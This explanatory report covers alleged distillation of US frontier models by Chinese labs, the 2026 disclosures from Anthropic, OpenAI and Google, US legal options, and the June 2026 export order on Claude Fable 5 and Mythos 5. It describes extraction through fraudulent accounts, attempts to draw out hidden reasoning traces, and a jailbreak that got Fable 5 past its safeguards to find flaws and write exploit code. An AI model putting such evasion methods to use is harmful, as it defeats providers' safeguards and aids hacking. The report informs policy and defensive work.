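# Chinese AI labs and the US government's options for protecting American frontier model developers

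## How a model can be copied through its service, and what US trade law controls

American developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, accuse several Chinese laboratories of training competing models on answers collected from American ones. They say people working for the laboratories bought access to models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, often through accounts that hid who they were, and kept the replies as training material, without stealing any files. Engineers call this technique distillation. It is an ordinary part of AI development and no law forbids it as such, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build competing models.

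At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some collection of output from American models could amount to theft of intellectual property. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitment, according to a US official cited in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times. The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and trade-list designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation.

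The US government can impose export controls or financial sanctions, add Chinese labs to a list of restricted foreign parties, or prosecute. It can also help American developers defend themselves, or pass new laws. Which option fits depends on what passes from an American model to a Chinese one, and on what each legal instrument covers.

### Training a student on a teacher's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on answers from a stronger model, the teacher. The developer first picks a skill the student lacks, such as debugging code, and writes prompts that exercise it. The developer's software sends these prompts to the teacher and collects the answers through an API, an interface that lets customers use a model without holding a copy of it. The developer then discards answers that are wrong, repetitive or badly written, and trains the student on the remaining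 pairs of prompts and answers until it tends to answer such questions as the teacher did.

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small case in which they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a second OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to make 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, an existing model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this method appeals to developers short of computing power because they can keep the answer to one expensive query and train on it repeatedly without going back to OpenAI. Because developers keep the answers, a provider that notices the copying can close the account to prevent further queries but can't take back what it has already delivered.

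Later Chinese papers describe more elaborate methods. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored this material before training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on a programming problem, and used the plans to help train a smaller model to coordinate the agents.

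Where a teacher's output enters depends on the stage of training. In pre-training a model learns to predict text across an enormous body of data, much of it from the public internet. Post-training then refines it, partly through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good solutions, and partly through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts hard problems and a reward signal strengthens the strategies that worked. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, names four uses of a teacher across these stages:

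- Synthetic examples. The teacher writes new tasks, scenarios and solutions, which supplement the finite stock of text on the internet.
- Reasoning traces. The teacher's step-by-step working, or chain of thought, shows the student how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. Many American developers hide these traces for that reason, though users can sometimes induce a model to reveal them.
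- Data cleaning. The teacher sorts through training material that came from elsewhere and removes duplicates, junk and subtle errors.
- Grading. The teacher judges the student's own attempts and so supplies the reward signal for reinforcement learning. Checking that 1 + 2 = 3 needs no great grader. Checking that a student has moved a whole codebase into another programming language with every feature intact needs a very capable one.

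When a developer uses the teacher model for cleaning and grading, the student may never train on a sentence the teacher wrote. These uses are "copying" only in a loose sense, and comparing the two models' prose would be unlikely to reveal them.

Most distillation provokes no complaint. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, as the image-generator developer Black Forest Labs did with its premium model. OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models into custom versions, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used distillation in developing its Olmo 3 model. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the provider's terms or access limits. American writers also call this adversarial distillation, a distillation attack or model extraction, though these terms do not all mean the same thing. CNAS reserves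 "adversarial" for large-scale extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary or of firms under its jurisdiction, so the term would not apply to an American start-up that did the same thing, even though the start-up would be breaking its contract. Chinese developers also seem unsure where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins. According to one person whom Reuters interviewed, several have asked Beijing's industry regulator to clarify the distinction.

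### How much a student gains

Nobody outside the laboratories can measure how much distillation has improved Chinese models. CNAS concedes that a clean test would require training a Chinese developer's base model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Analysts have neither the base model nor the data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models does not settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science tests than on abstract puzzles. This could be because their developers distilled the skills that are easiest to extract, or because they simply spent limited resources on the skills that earn money.

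CNAS argues that well-funded firms in a fiercely competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake if distillation did not help them. That is decent evidence that the firms believe it helps, but it does not show how much. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that favours government action, gives reasons for doubt. A teacher model's outputs can interact unpredictably with what the student model has already learned and do not always improve it, and reinforcement learning may gain little from them. Using the teacher as a grader partly answers the second doubt, because its grades feed directly into reinforcement learning.

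People close to the matter also disagree. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. More recent reporting suggests that at least one laboratory benefits from distillation. An anonymous source with knowledge of Zhipu AI said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had partly delayed its next flagship model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. That account is consistent with the view of Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, who told VOA, in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), that blocking distillation hurts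 soonest in post-training, where developers improve a model between major releases. He expects limits on computing power to matter more for the large pre-training runs behind a new flagship.

### The Chinese laboratories

Five companies recur in the American accusations and in the measures that Washington has taken or considered.

- DeepSeek develops the R1 reasoning model and has worked with the Chinese technology company Huawei on systems that use Huawei's own AI chips.
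- Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and attributes that model's gains to changes in its architecture, denying that they came from distillation. It rents much of its computing power abroad.
- MiniMax makes the M2 series and claims that one of these models, M2.7, assisted in its own training.
- Zhipu AI, which trades as Z.ai, makes the GLM models. It released GLM-5.4 in November 2026 while the larger GLM-5.5 ran late, and like DeepSeek it has worked with Huawei.
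- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models and relies more than most Chinese developers on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips.

DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot publish open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, and American cloud companies offer some of them. Publication spreads whatever a model has learned, because other Chinese developers can distil from it and no American provider can refuse them.

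### Answers and weights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the architecture, which determines how those numbers combine, they make up the working model. A thief who copies a frontier model's weights gets all of its abilities at once and can run or alter it without the owner's knowledge. A developer who distils the model gets only text from it, still needs a base model and the computing power to train it, and ends up with an approximation of selected skills. IAPS cites Anthropic's observation that distillation at scale takes substantial computing power, which is one reason both think chip controls remain relevant.

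American companies have spent heavily on guarding their weights against hackers and disloyal staff. Those defences do nothing against distillation, because a distiller doesn't need the weights. Export law also distinguishes between access to weights and ordinary use of a model. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which placed certain closed model weights under export control along with advanced chips, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Weights may be controllable even without the rule. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, concludes that giving someone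 access to weights is "probably" a release of technology under the general rules. An ordinary user's position is different, because they receive only replies and see neither the weights nor the source code.

### What each American instrument attaches to

US export controls apply to items, which the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define as commodities, software or technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the EAR. "Technology" here means only information necessary for the development, production, use or upkeep of an item, whether in a blueprint, a formula or a conversation. Information outside that definition is not subject to the EAR, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, and most published information is also exempt. An item that is subject to the EAR needs a licence only if another rule requires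 one because of what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it or what they will do with it.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States in any manner, so emailing a controlled chip design to Shanghai is an export, just as mailing the chip is. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, and is called a deemed export. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release occurs when a foreign person learns the technology or source code by inspecting an item or through a spoken or written exchange. If a Californian company lets a Chinese engineer on a work visa read controlled source code, the law treats the code as having been exported to China. US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected groups do not count as foreign persons. The deemed-export rule also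 excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer executes and people cannot readily read.

These definitions cover transfers, so they are harder to apply when a company rents out the use of a computer. In an advisory opinion, BIS (2009) told a company that providing computing capacity over the internet is a service outside the EAR, since the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. The provider therefore need not ask a customer's nationality. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended this reasoning to programs that customers use online without downloading, because no software leaves the country, although there "may be" an export of technology. Both opinions concerned conventional cloud computing, not systems that generate new answers to a customer's questions. Whether access to such a system is an export became a legal dispute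 in June 2026, when Commerce ordered Anthropic to withhold two models from foreign nationals.

In the 2009 opinion, BIS also described an exception under which an American who knows that a service will directly assist certain missile programmes, or chemical or biological weapons, needs a licence for it even if no controlled item is involved. The exception does not apply to training a rival chatbot, but it shows that export law can cover services when a rule is written to do so, which matters for what Congress or BIS could do.

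The Entity List restricts supplies to named parties. A supplier needs a licence to send a listed company the items specified in its entry, and BIS usually refuses to grant one. BIS began publishing the list in 1997 to name foreign organisations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides who goes on the list.

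BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025) confirm that a company can be listed for conduct that involved no item subject to the EAR. Distillation could therefore put a laboratory on the list even if nothing was exported. But the resulting licence requirement covers only items subject to the EAR. BIS advises caution in all dealings with a listed party but does not ban dealings altogether; even a bank transfer remains lawful if it has no connection with an unlawful transaction. A listed laboratory would lose lawful access to American servers, but if a model's answers are not items under the EAR, the listing would not stop the laboratory from buying them.

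Sanctions go further because they cover almost any kind of property or dealing. Most rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict transactions with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers them. When it imposes blocking sanctions, Americans must freeze any property of the named party that they hold, and OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) explains that they generally may not do business with that party. The same rules apply to any company in which blocked parties together own half or more. A blocking order would therefore bar an American provider from selling a subscription to a Chinese laboratory, while an Entity List entry might not. However, IEEPA's Berman Amendment stops the president from using the act to regulate "informational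 materials", and the Harvard Law Review essay says that a model's outputs arguably fall into that category.

In a criminal case, a prosecutor has to show what a particular person did, such as taking a trade secret or deceiving a company for gain. Breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime. Trade-secret law fits distillation poorly because the provider willingly sells each answer to its customers. IAPS suggests that a model's capabilities, extracted in aggregate, might still meet the federal definition of a trade secret, but acknowledges that this would be a novel reading.

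The Entity List and blocking sanctions both depend on a supplier knowing whom it is supplying. A shipment of servers has a delivery address, and a bank can check a name against a list. Access to a model can pass through a cloud platform, a routing service or a reseller, which sells access to users the provider does not serve. At each step, the company running the model may know less about the end user. A ban on serving Moonshot or Zhipu would still bind the provider, but the provider might not know it was serving either company. A further question is which of these instruments, if any, applies to an answer sent over the internet to a customer whose identity is hidden.

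## The extraction campaigns reported in 2026

Almost everything the public knows about these hidden customers comes from the companies that served them. Within eleven days in February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each described attempts to copy their models. Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, and three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in September.

The suspicion goes back to at least 2024, when Microsoft security researchers noticed people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek drawing large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, according to *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, a Just Security article that argues for sanctions. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 at a reported training cost of about $6 million, a small fraction of what American labs were spending. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said at the time that there was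 "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled from OpenAI's models.

### What three American companies reported in February

On 12 February OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China. Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2026), quoted OpenAI as accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories in order to train the next generation of R1. OpenAI said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences. According to Just Security, OpenAI also alleged in the memo that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs automatically and hid the source of their requests behind third parties. OpenAI said these methods had changed as it added new protections, and called the whole operation a "maturing ecosystem".

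Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which Google normally condenses before showing it to users. The prompts covered many kinds of task, and Google inferred that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

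Google named no company or country in connection with this campaign. It attributed extraction attempts in general to researchers and private firms "all over the world". CNAS and Just Security both cite the Google report in making the case against Chinese labs, but the report supports only the broader claim that people try to distil American models on a large scale.

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, posted on 23 February 2026. Anthropic wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and it said the labs had gained access through resellers.

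MiniMax generated most of the traffic, over 13 million exchanges on coding and software tool use. Anthropic says it caught this campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot targeted a wider range of skills in over 3.4 million exchanges, including data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer as an AI agent. It later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

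DeepSeek's campaign was far smaller, at a little over 150,000 exchanges. In some, Claude graded answers against a rubric for use in reinforcement learning. In others, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. DeepSeek also had Claude write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks this was probably to train DeepSeek's models to avoid censored subjects.

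Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with "high confidence". It relied on IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched details of the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans.

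Spread evenly, 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts come to fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer could reach alone, so the volume from any one account may not have looked unusual. Anthropic describes the telltale sign as coordination, with variations on one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The DeepSeek accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests in sync.

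### Alibaba and the later disclosures

Anthropic made its largest accusation in a letter of 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. It wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The alleged total averages about 640,000 exchanges a day and is nearly twice the combined total for the three laboratories in the February post.

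Anthropic also used the letter to lobby Congress. It sent the letter the day before a committee hearing and asked Congress to make it easier for American laboratories to share threat information, to close gaps in the chip controls and to penalise Chinese laboratories that distil. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*, Anthropic said the campaign was designed to help Qwen acquire capabilities of Mythos Preview, a frontier Claude model. Anthropic also complained that Alibaba had continued after the White House warned foreign entities in a memo about harvesting American systems. The memo came out on 23 April, a day after the campaign began.

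By July, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, was saying that "virtually all of China's leading labs" were distilling American models (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). He added that Anthropic was shutting down millions of accounts a week that facilitated this. This figure is hard to reconcile with the 24,000 and 25,000 accounts in the company's written disclosures. Chhabra may have been counting every account that a reseller had opened, whatever the reseller's customers were doing, whereas the written figures cover accounts that Anthropic had tied to a named lab.

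Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report released in September, covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*, Anthropic said it had disrupted further attacks by seven China-based laboratories since its February post, and that the attacks targeted its generally available models. ThePrint lists Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and the electronics maker Xiaomi among the laboratories Anthropic named. The report also covers hacking and fraud, but only one of its misuse cases, a distillation case, involved Claude's Fable or Mythos classes.

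### The September advisory and China's reply

The White House memo in April blamed foreign entities "principally based in China" but did not name them. On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The title of the NSA's announcement accuses Chinese companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the six include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax, and the advisory describes which American models each company had targeted since late 2024 and how it had disguised its requests.

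*US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) reports that the targets were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which makes Grok. The agencies said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker charge than acting on the government's orders. They also claimed that distillation enhances China's military and cyberattack capabilities. Reuters had reported on 31 July that Chinese military researchers were using outputs from American models to train domestic systems.

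The advisory's boldest claim is that distillation is "not a supplement" to the companies' model development but "the critical core of it", as quoted in CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. The advisory infers this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are good evidence that the companies value the data but don't show that their models would be much worse without it. Showing that would take evidence about the models.

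Beijing rejected all the allegations. The Chinese embassy in Washington called them a "deliberate attack" on China's progress in AI, and the foreign ministry credited that progress to self-reliance. According to Chen and Li (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, the commerce ministry said the charges were groundless and had no legal basis. The ministry also called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the charges as a pretext to act against Chinese companies.

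*America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from Fudan University, was the longest Chinese reply and came earlier, in May. It accuses the Americans of a double standard and gives examples. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early open models, both learned from the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models. Anthropic itself agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded about 7 million pirated books for training. When the American company Cursor released its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026, developers discovered that Cursor had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

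The Composer example is weaker than the others. Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for anyone to build on, so Cursor did not have to deceive Moonshot to get it. Alpaca and Vicuna are closer parallels, and they support the Chinese argument that training on a rival's outputs is ordinary practice in the field. But they are not a defense against the American complaint about tens of thousands of accounts opened under false identities. The US government would have a stronger case against the false accounts than against the training.

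### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's February post, which it said it published "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", only summarizes that evidence. It contains no logs, account records or payment data, and its one sample prompt only approximates the prompts Anthropic received. Anyone can look up when MiniMax released a model or read the public profile of a senior Moonshot engineer, but only Anthropic can see the traffic it matched to them. Anthropic has ordinary reasons to withhold such records, which could expose other customers and reveal to distillers how it caught them.

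The same difficulty applies to Google's findings. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's report as a self-assessment that casts the company as "the victim and the hero", and adds that this is not unusual for such reports. Anthropic's post also argues for chip controls, which the company had long supported.

Only the laboratories know which answers they kept and which models they trained on them, so even complete logs of what Anthropic's servers sent would leave gaps. The counts also depend on Anthropic's judgement of which requests were for distillation, because it says one network of more than 20,000 accounts deliberately mixed these with unrelated requests. An outsider cannot tell how well Anthropic separated the two.

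The accusations have some corroboration. OpenAI and Anthropic both accuse DeepSeek, and each has its own records. The September advisory from three government agencies adds support, but it may not be fully independent, because Anthropic had already said it was passing technical indicators to the authorities.

The US government needs different levels of proof for different measures. Officials can add a company to the Entity List if they have "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it meets the grounds for listing. According to Just Security, the public record meets that standard. A prosecutor would have to prove in court who was behind the accounts.

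The evidence that outsiders can examine most easily comes from China. In November 2026 Reuters, in the investigation carried by The Straits Times, reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Companies had written software to automate the work, and specialist workers prepared the training material. The papers Reuters describes name the American models used in the research.

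This confirms that Chinese developers train on American outputs, but it is weak evidence about the covert campaigns. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University team that worked with o1 made only thousands of training examples, while Anthropic alleges millions of exchanges, and researchers who name their teacher model in a paper are not hiding it. Reuters found no instruction in the Chinese government documents it reviewed to distil American models, but it did find official encouragement of distillation in general. This included guidance that eight agencies issued for factories in January 2026 as part of a push to spread cheap, small models through Chinese manufacturing.

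### How much text the campaigns collected

An exchange may be one line or a long computer program, so Anthropic's counts are a poor measure of how much text the laboratories obtained. Text is usually measured in tokens, chunks about the size of a short word. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimates that the 16 million exchanges in the February post contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. CNAS also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for the supervised fine-tuning of R1. CNAS concludes that the extracted volume, "even divided among the three" laboratories, exceeds that dataset "by orders of magnitude".

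Dividing Lambert's totals by 16 million exchanges gives an average of about 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table applies that average to each laboratory.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported | Tokens implied | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 122–325 billion | 19–51 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | 5–13 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 |
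| All three | over 16 million | 150–400 billion | 23–63 |

"Orders of magnitude" should mean a factor of at least 100. Even on Lambert's highest estimate, the combined total is less than 100 times the R1 dataset. Split equally among the three laboratories, as CNAS frames the comparison, the total would give each 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the R1 dataset, which is roughly one order of magnitude.

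The actual split was very uneven. MiniMax's share is far larger than the R1 dataset, but DeepSeek's is smaller. DeepSeek's exchanges would have had to average about 43,000 tokens to match its own fine-tuning data, well above Lambert's upper figure. That is possible, because the average for all three laboratories may not hold for each one. But MiniMax's long coding tasks could just as easily have raised the average, in which case DeepSeek's share would be even smaller.

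CNAS published its report on 2 June, eight days before Anthropic's letter about Alibaba. If Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges had the same average length, they would total between 270 billion and 720 billion tokens, or 42 to 113 times the R1 dataset. Only the top of that range would support the phrase. But Lambert made his estimate for the earlier campaigns, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Alibaba's exchanges were similar in length.

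The comparison has other weaknesses. A fine-tuning dataset contains only what remains after a developer discards the poor answers, while Lambert's figure covers everything that passed between the laboratories and Claude. R1 also came out more than a year before Anthropic's post, so its dataset gives only a sense of scale. CNAS adds 1 billion to 2.5 billion tokens for the campaign against Gemini, although Google says it protected the reasoning that the campaign targeted.

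The volume of tokens extracted is a poor guide to their value. CNAS argues that these tokens are probably worth more than most because a distiller can target skills, such as software engineering, that models don't learn well from public data. When Claude acts as a grader, it may output only a score, but thousands of reliable scores could shape a model's training. DeepSeek's small campaign could therefore have mattered more than its token count suggests.

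### How much distillation contributes

The US official who told Reuters that distillation was the main reason for the narrowed gap gave no figure. Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been "a year to 18 months" had Chinese firms not distilled, so by his estimates distillation has roughly halved it.

Anthropic can measure the present lead by comparing models, but Chhabra's other figure assumes that Chinese laboratories never had the data, and his quoted remarks do not explain how he arrived at it. It is also unclear how far the lead has shrunk. Just Security puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months, which is within Chhabra's range for July 2026. An average can hide a trend, and the two estimates may use different measures. Still, if the lag has held fairly steady, distillation has at most kept it from growing, which is harder to demonstrate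 than a reduction in the lag.

The two people close to Chinese developers who called distillation one factor among several did not deny that it helps. The Fudan University essay develops their position, arguing that a student model can approximate a teacher model's performance on particular tasks but cannot acquire its architecture or running efficiency from its answers. The essay cites DeepSeek's work on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs different parts of a text, as an advance that did not come from copying.

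The argument is sound, but it explains only how Chinese models became cheap to run, not where they learned to write good code. The essay also concedes that American measures against distillation will probably raise costs in the late stages of training and leave a shortage of high-quality synthetic data. Those effects would be unlikely if Chinese developers made little use of American outputs.

On the other side, CNAS cites Chinese engineers to support its view that distillation is worthwhile. Wang Xiang, also of Fudan University, has said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and Zhang Chi, a former engineer at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, appeared to confirm in an interview that the practice is widespread. CNAS also notes that China has few counterparts to American firms such as Scale AI, which sell expert-made training data, and suggests that distillation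 may fill the gap. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who distilled o1, like Wang, warned that relying too much on the technique could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. This evidence makes it likely that Chinese developers rely on American outputs, perhaps heavily, but it doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of their own work.

There are few direct measurements of how much distillation improves a model. CNAS reports that Epoch AI tested some publicly available distilled models and found that distillation meaningfully improved performance on specific benchmarks. This result does not show how much millions of Claude exchanges improved a large commercial model that its developer was also improving in other ways.

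The controlled test CNAS describes would need both the Chinese developer's base model and the distilled data. If a laboratory collected answers from several American companies and cloud platforms, each holds records of only the answers it supplied. CNAS cites an Epoch AI projection that training runs on the necessary scale will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

The gains from distillation also compound, because a model that has learned from good examples solves more problems in reinforcement learning and so learns more from them. There is no obvious way to divide credit for that later progress between the distilled examples and the developer's own training. Just Security points out that the returns probably vary with the skill, the model's architecture and how well a laboratory works the data into its own training. A finding about MiniMax therefore might not hold for DeepSeek.

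A careful result might also become outdated quickly. Early distillers mostly copied chains of thought, and other uses of a teacher model came later. CNAS expects a grader to have a substantially different effect on problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve than on those that take 10 million. It recommends controlled experiments on several methods and model sizes, which could at least give reference points, and closer study of what Chinese developers say to one another about distillation.

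## The June 2026 order on access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to withhold its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from foreign nationals everywhere. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

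The order responded to fears that foreigners would use the models for hacking, not to distillation, and it applied to the American developer rather than a Chinese laboratory. It is still relevant to distillation because Commerce treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. If that interpretation is correct, BIS can already require a licence before an American company answers a Chinese customer's prompts; otherwise, BIS would probably need Congress to give it that power.

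### From the order to its withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to the general public and refused many requests related to cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

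The order came three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It was an is-informed letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a licence for specified exports and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

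The requirement covered Anthropic's own staff, so a Canadian engineer on a work visa in California would have needed a licence to use the models she worked on. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so that night it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The two sides disagree about how serious the danger was. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and used it to make the model identify flaws in software. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government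 directive to suspend access* (2026), issued that night, described a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.

On 30 June, Anthropic disclosed that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic said that every model in its own tests, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. If those results are right, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from a Chinese model.

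Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Three days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the technical evidence behind the order and asked whether Commerce had judged other models with similar abilities, including open-weight ones, by the same standard.

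On 26 June Lutnick eased the order for what he called "certain trusted partners". Mythos 5 could now go to organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees without a licence, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. But he left the restriction on Fable 5 in place, so for a few days some organisations could use Mythos 5 while nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5, the more guarded model. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request and without an export order.

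Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable refuse more harmless coding requests. Lutnick said Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report "any malicious activity", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Malicious activity could include distillation campaigns, though Lutnick did not mention them.

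Sacks and Anthropic agree that the jailbreak prompted the order. The order's timing and scope also make little sense as a defence against distillation. The campaign that Anthropic blamed on Alibaba ended on 5 June, four days before either model came out, and Commerce did not restrict the older Claude models that Chinese labs had allegedly been copying.

### The two provisions Lutnick cited

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal grounds given in the letter. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. That section allows Commerce to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is section 744.22 of the EAR, which allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence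 when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

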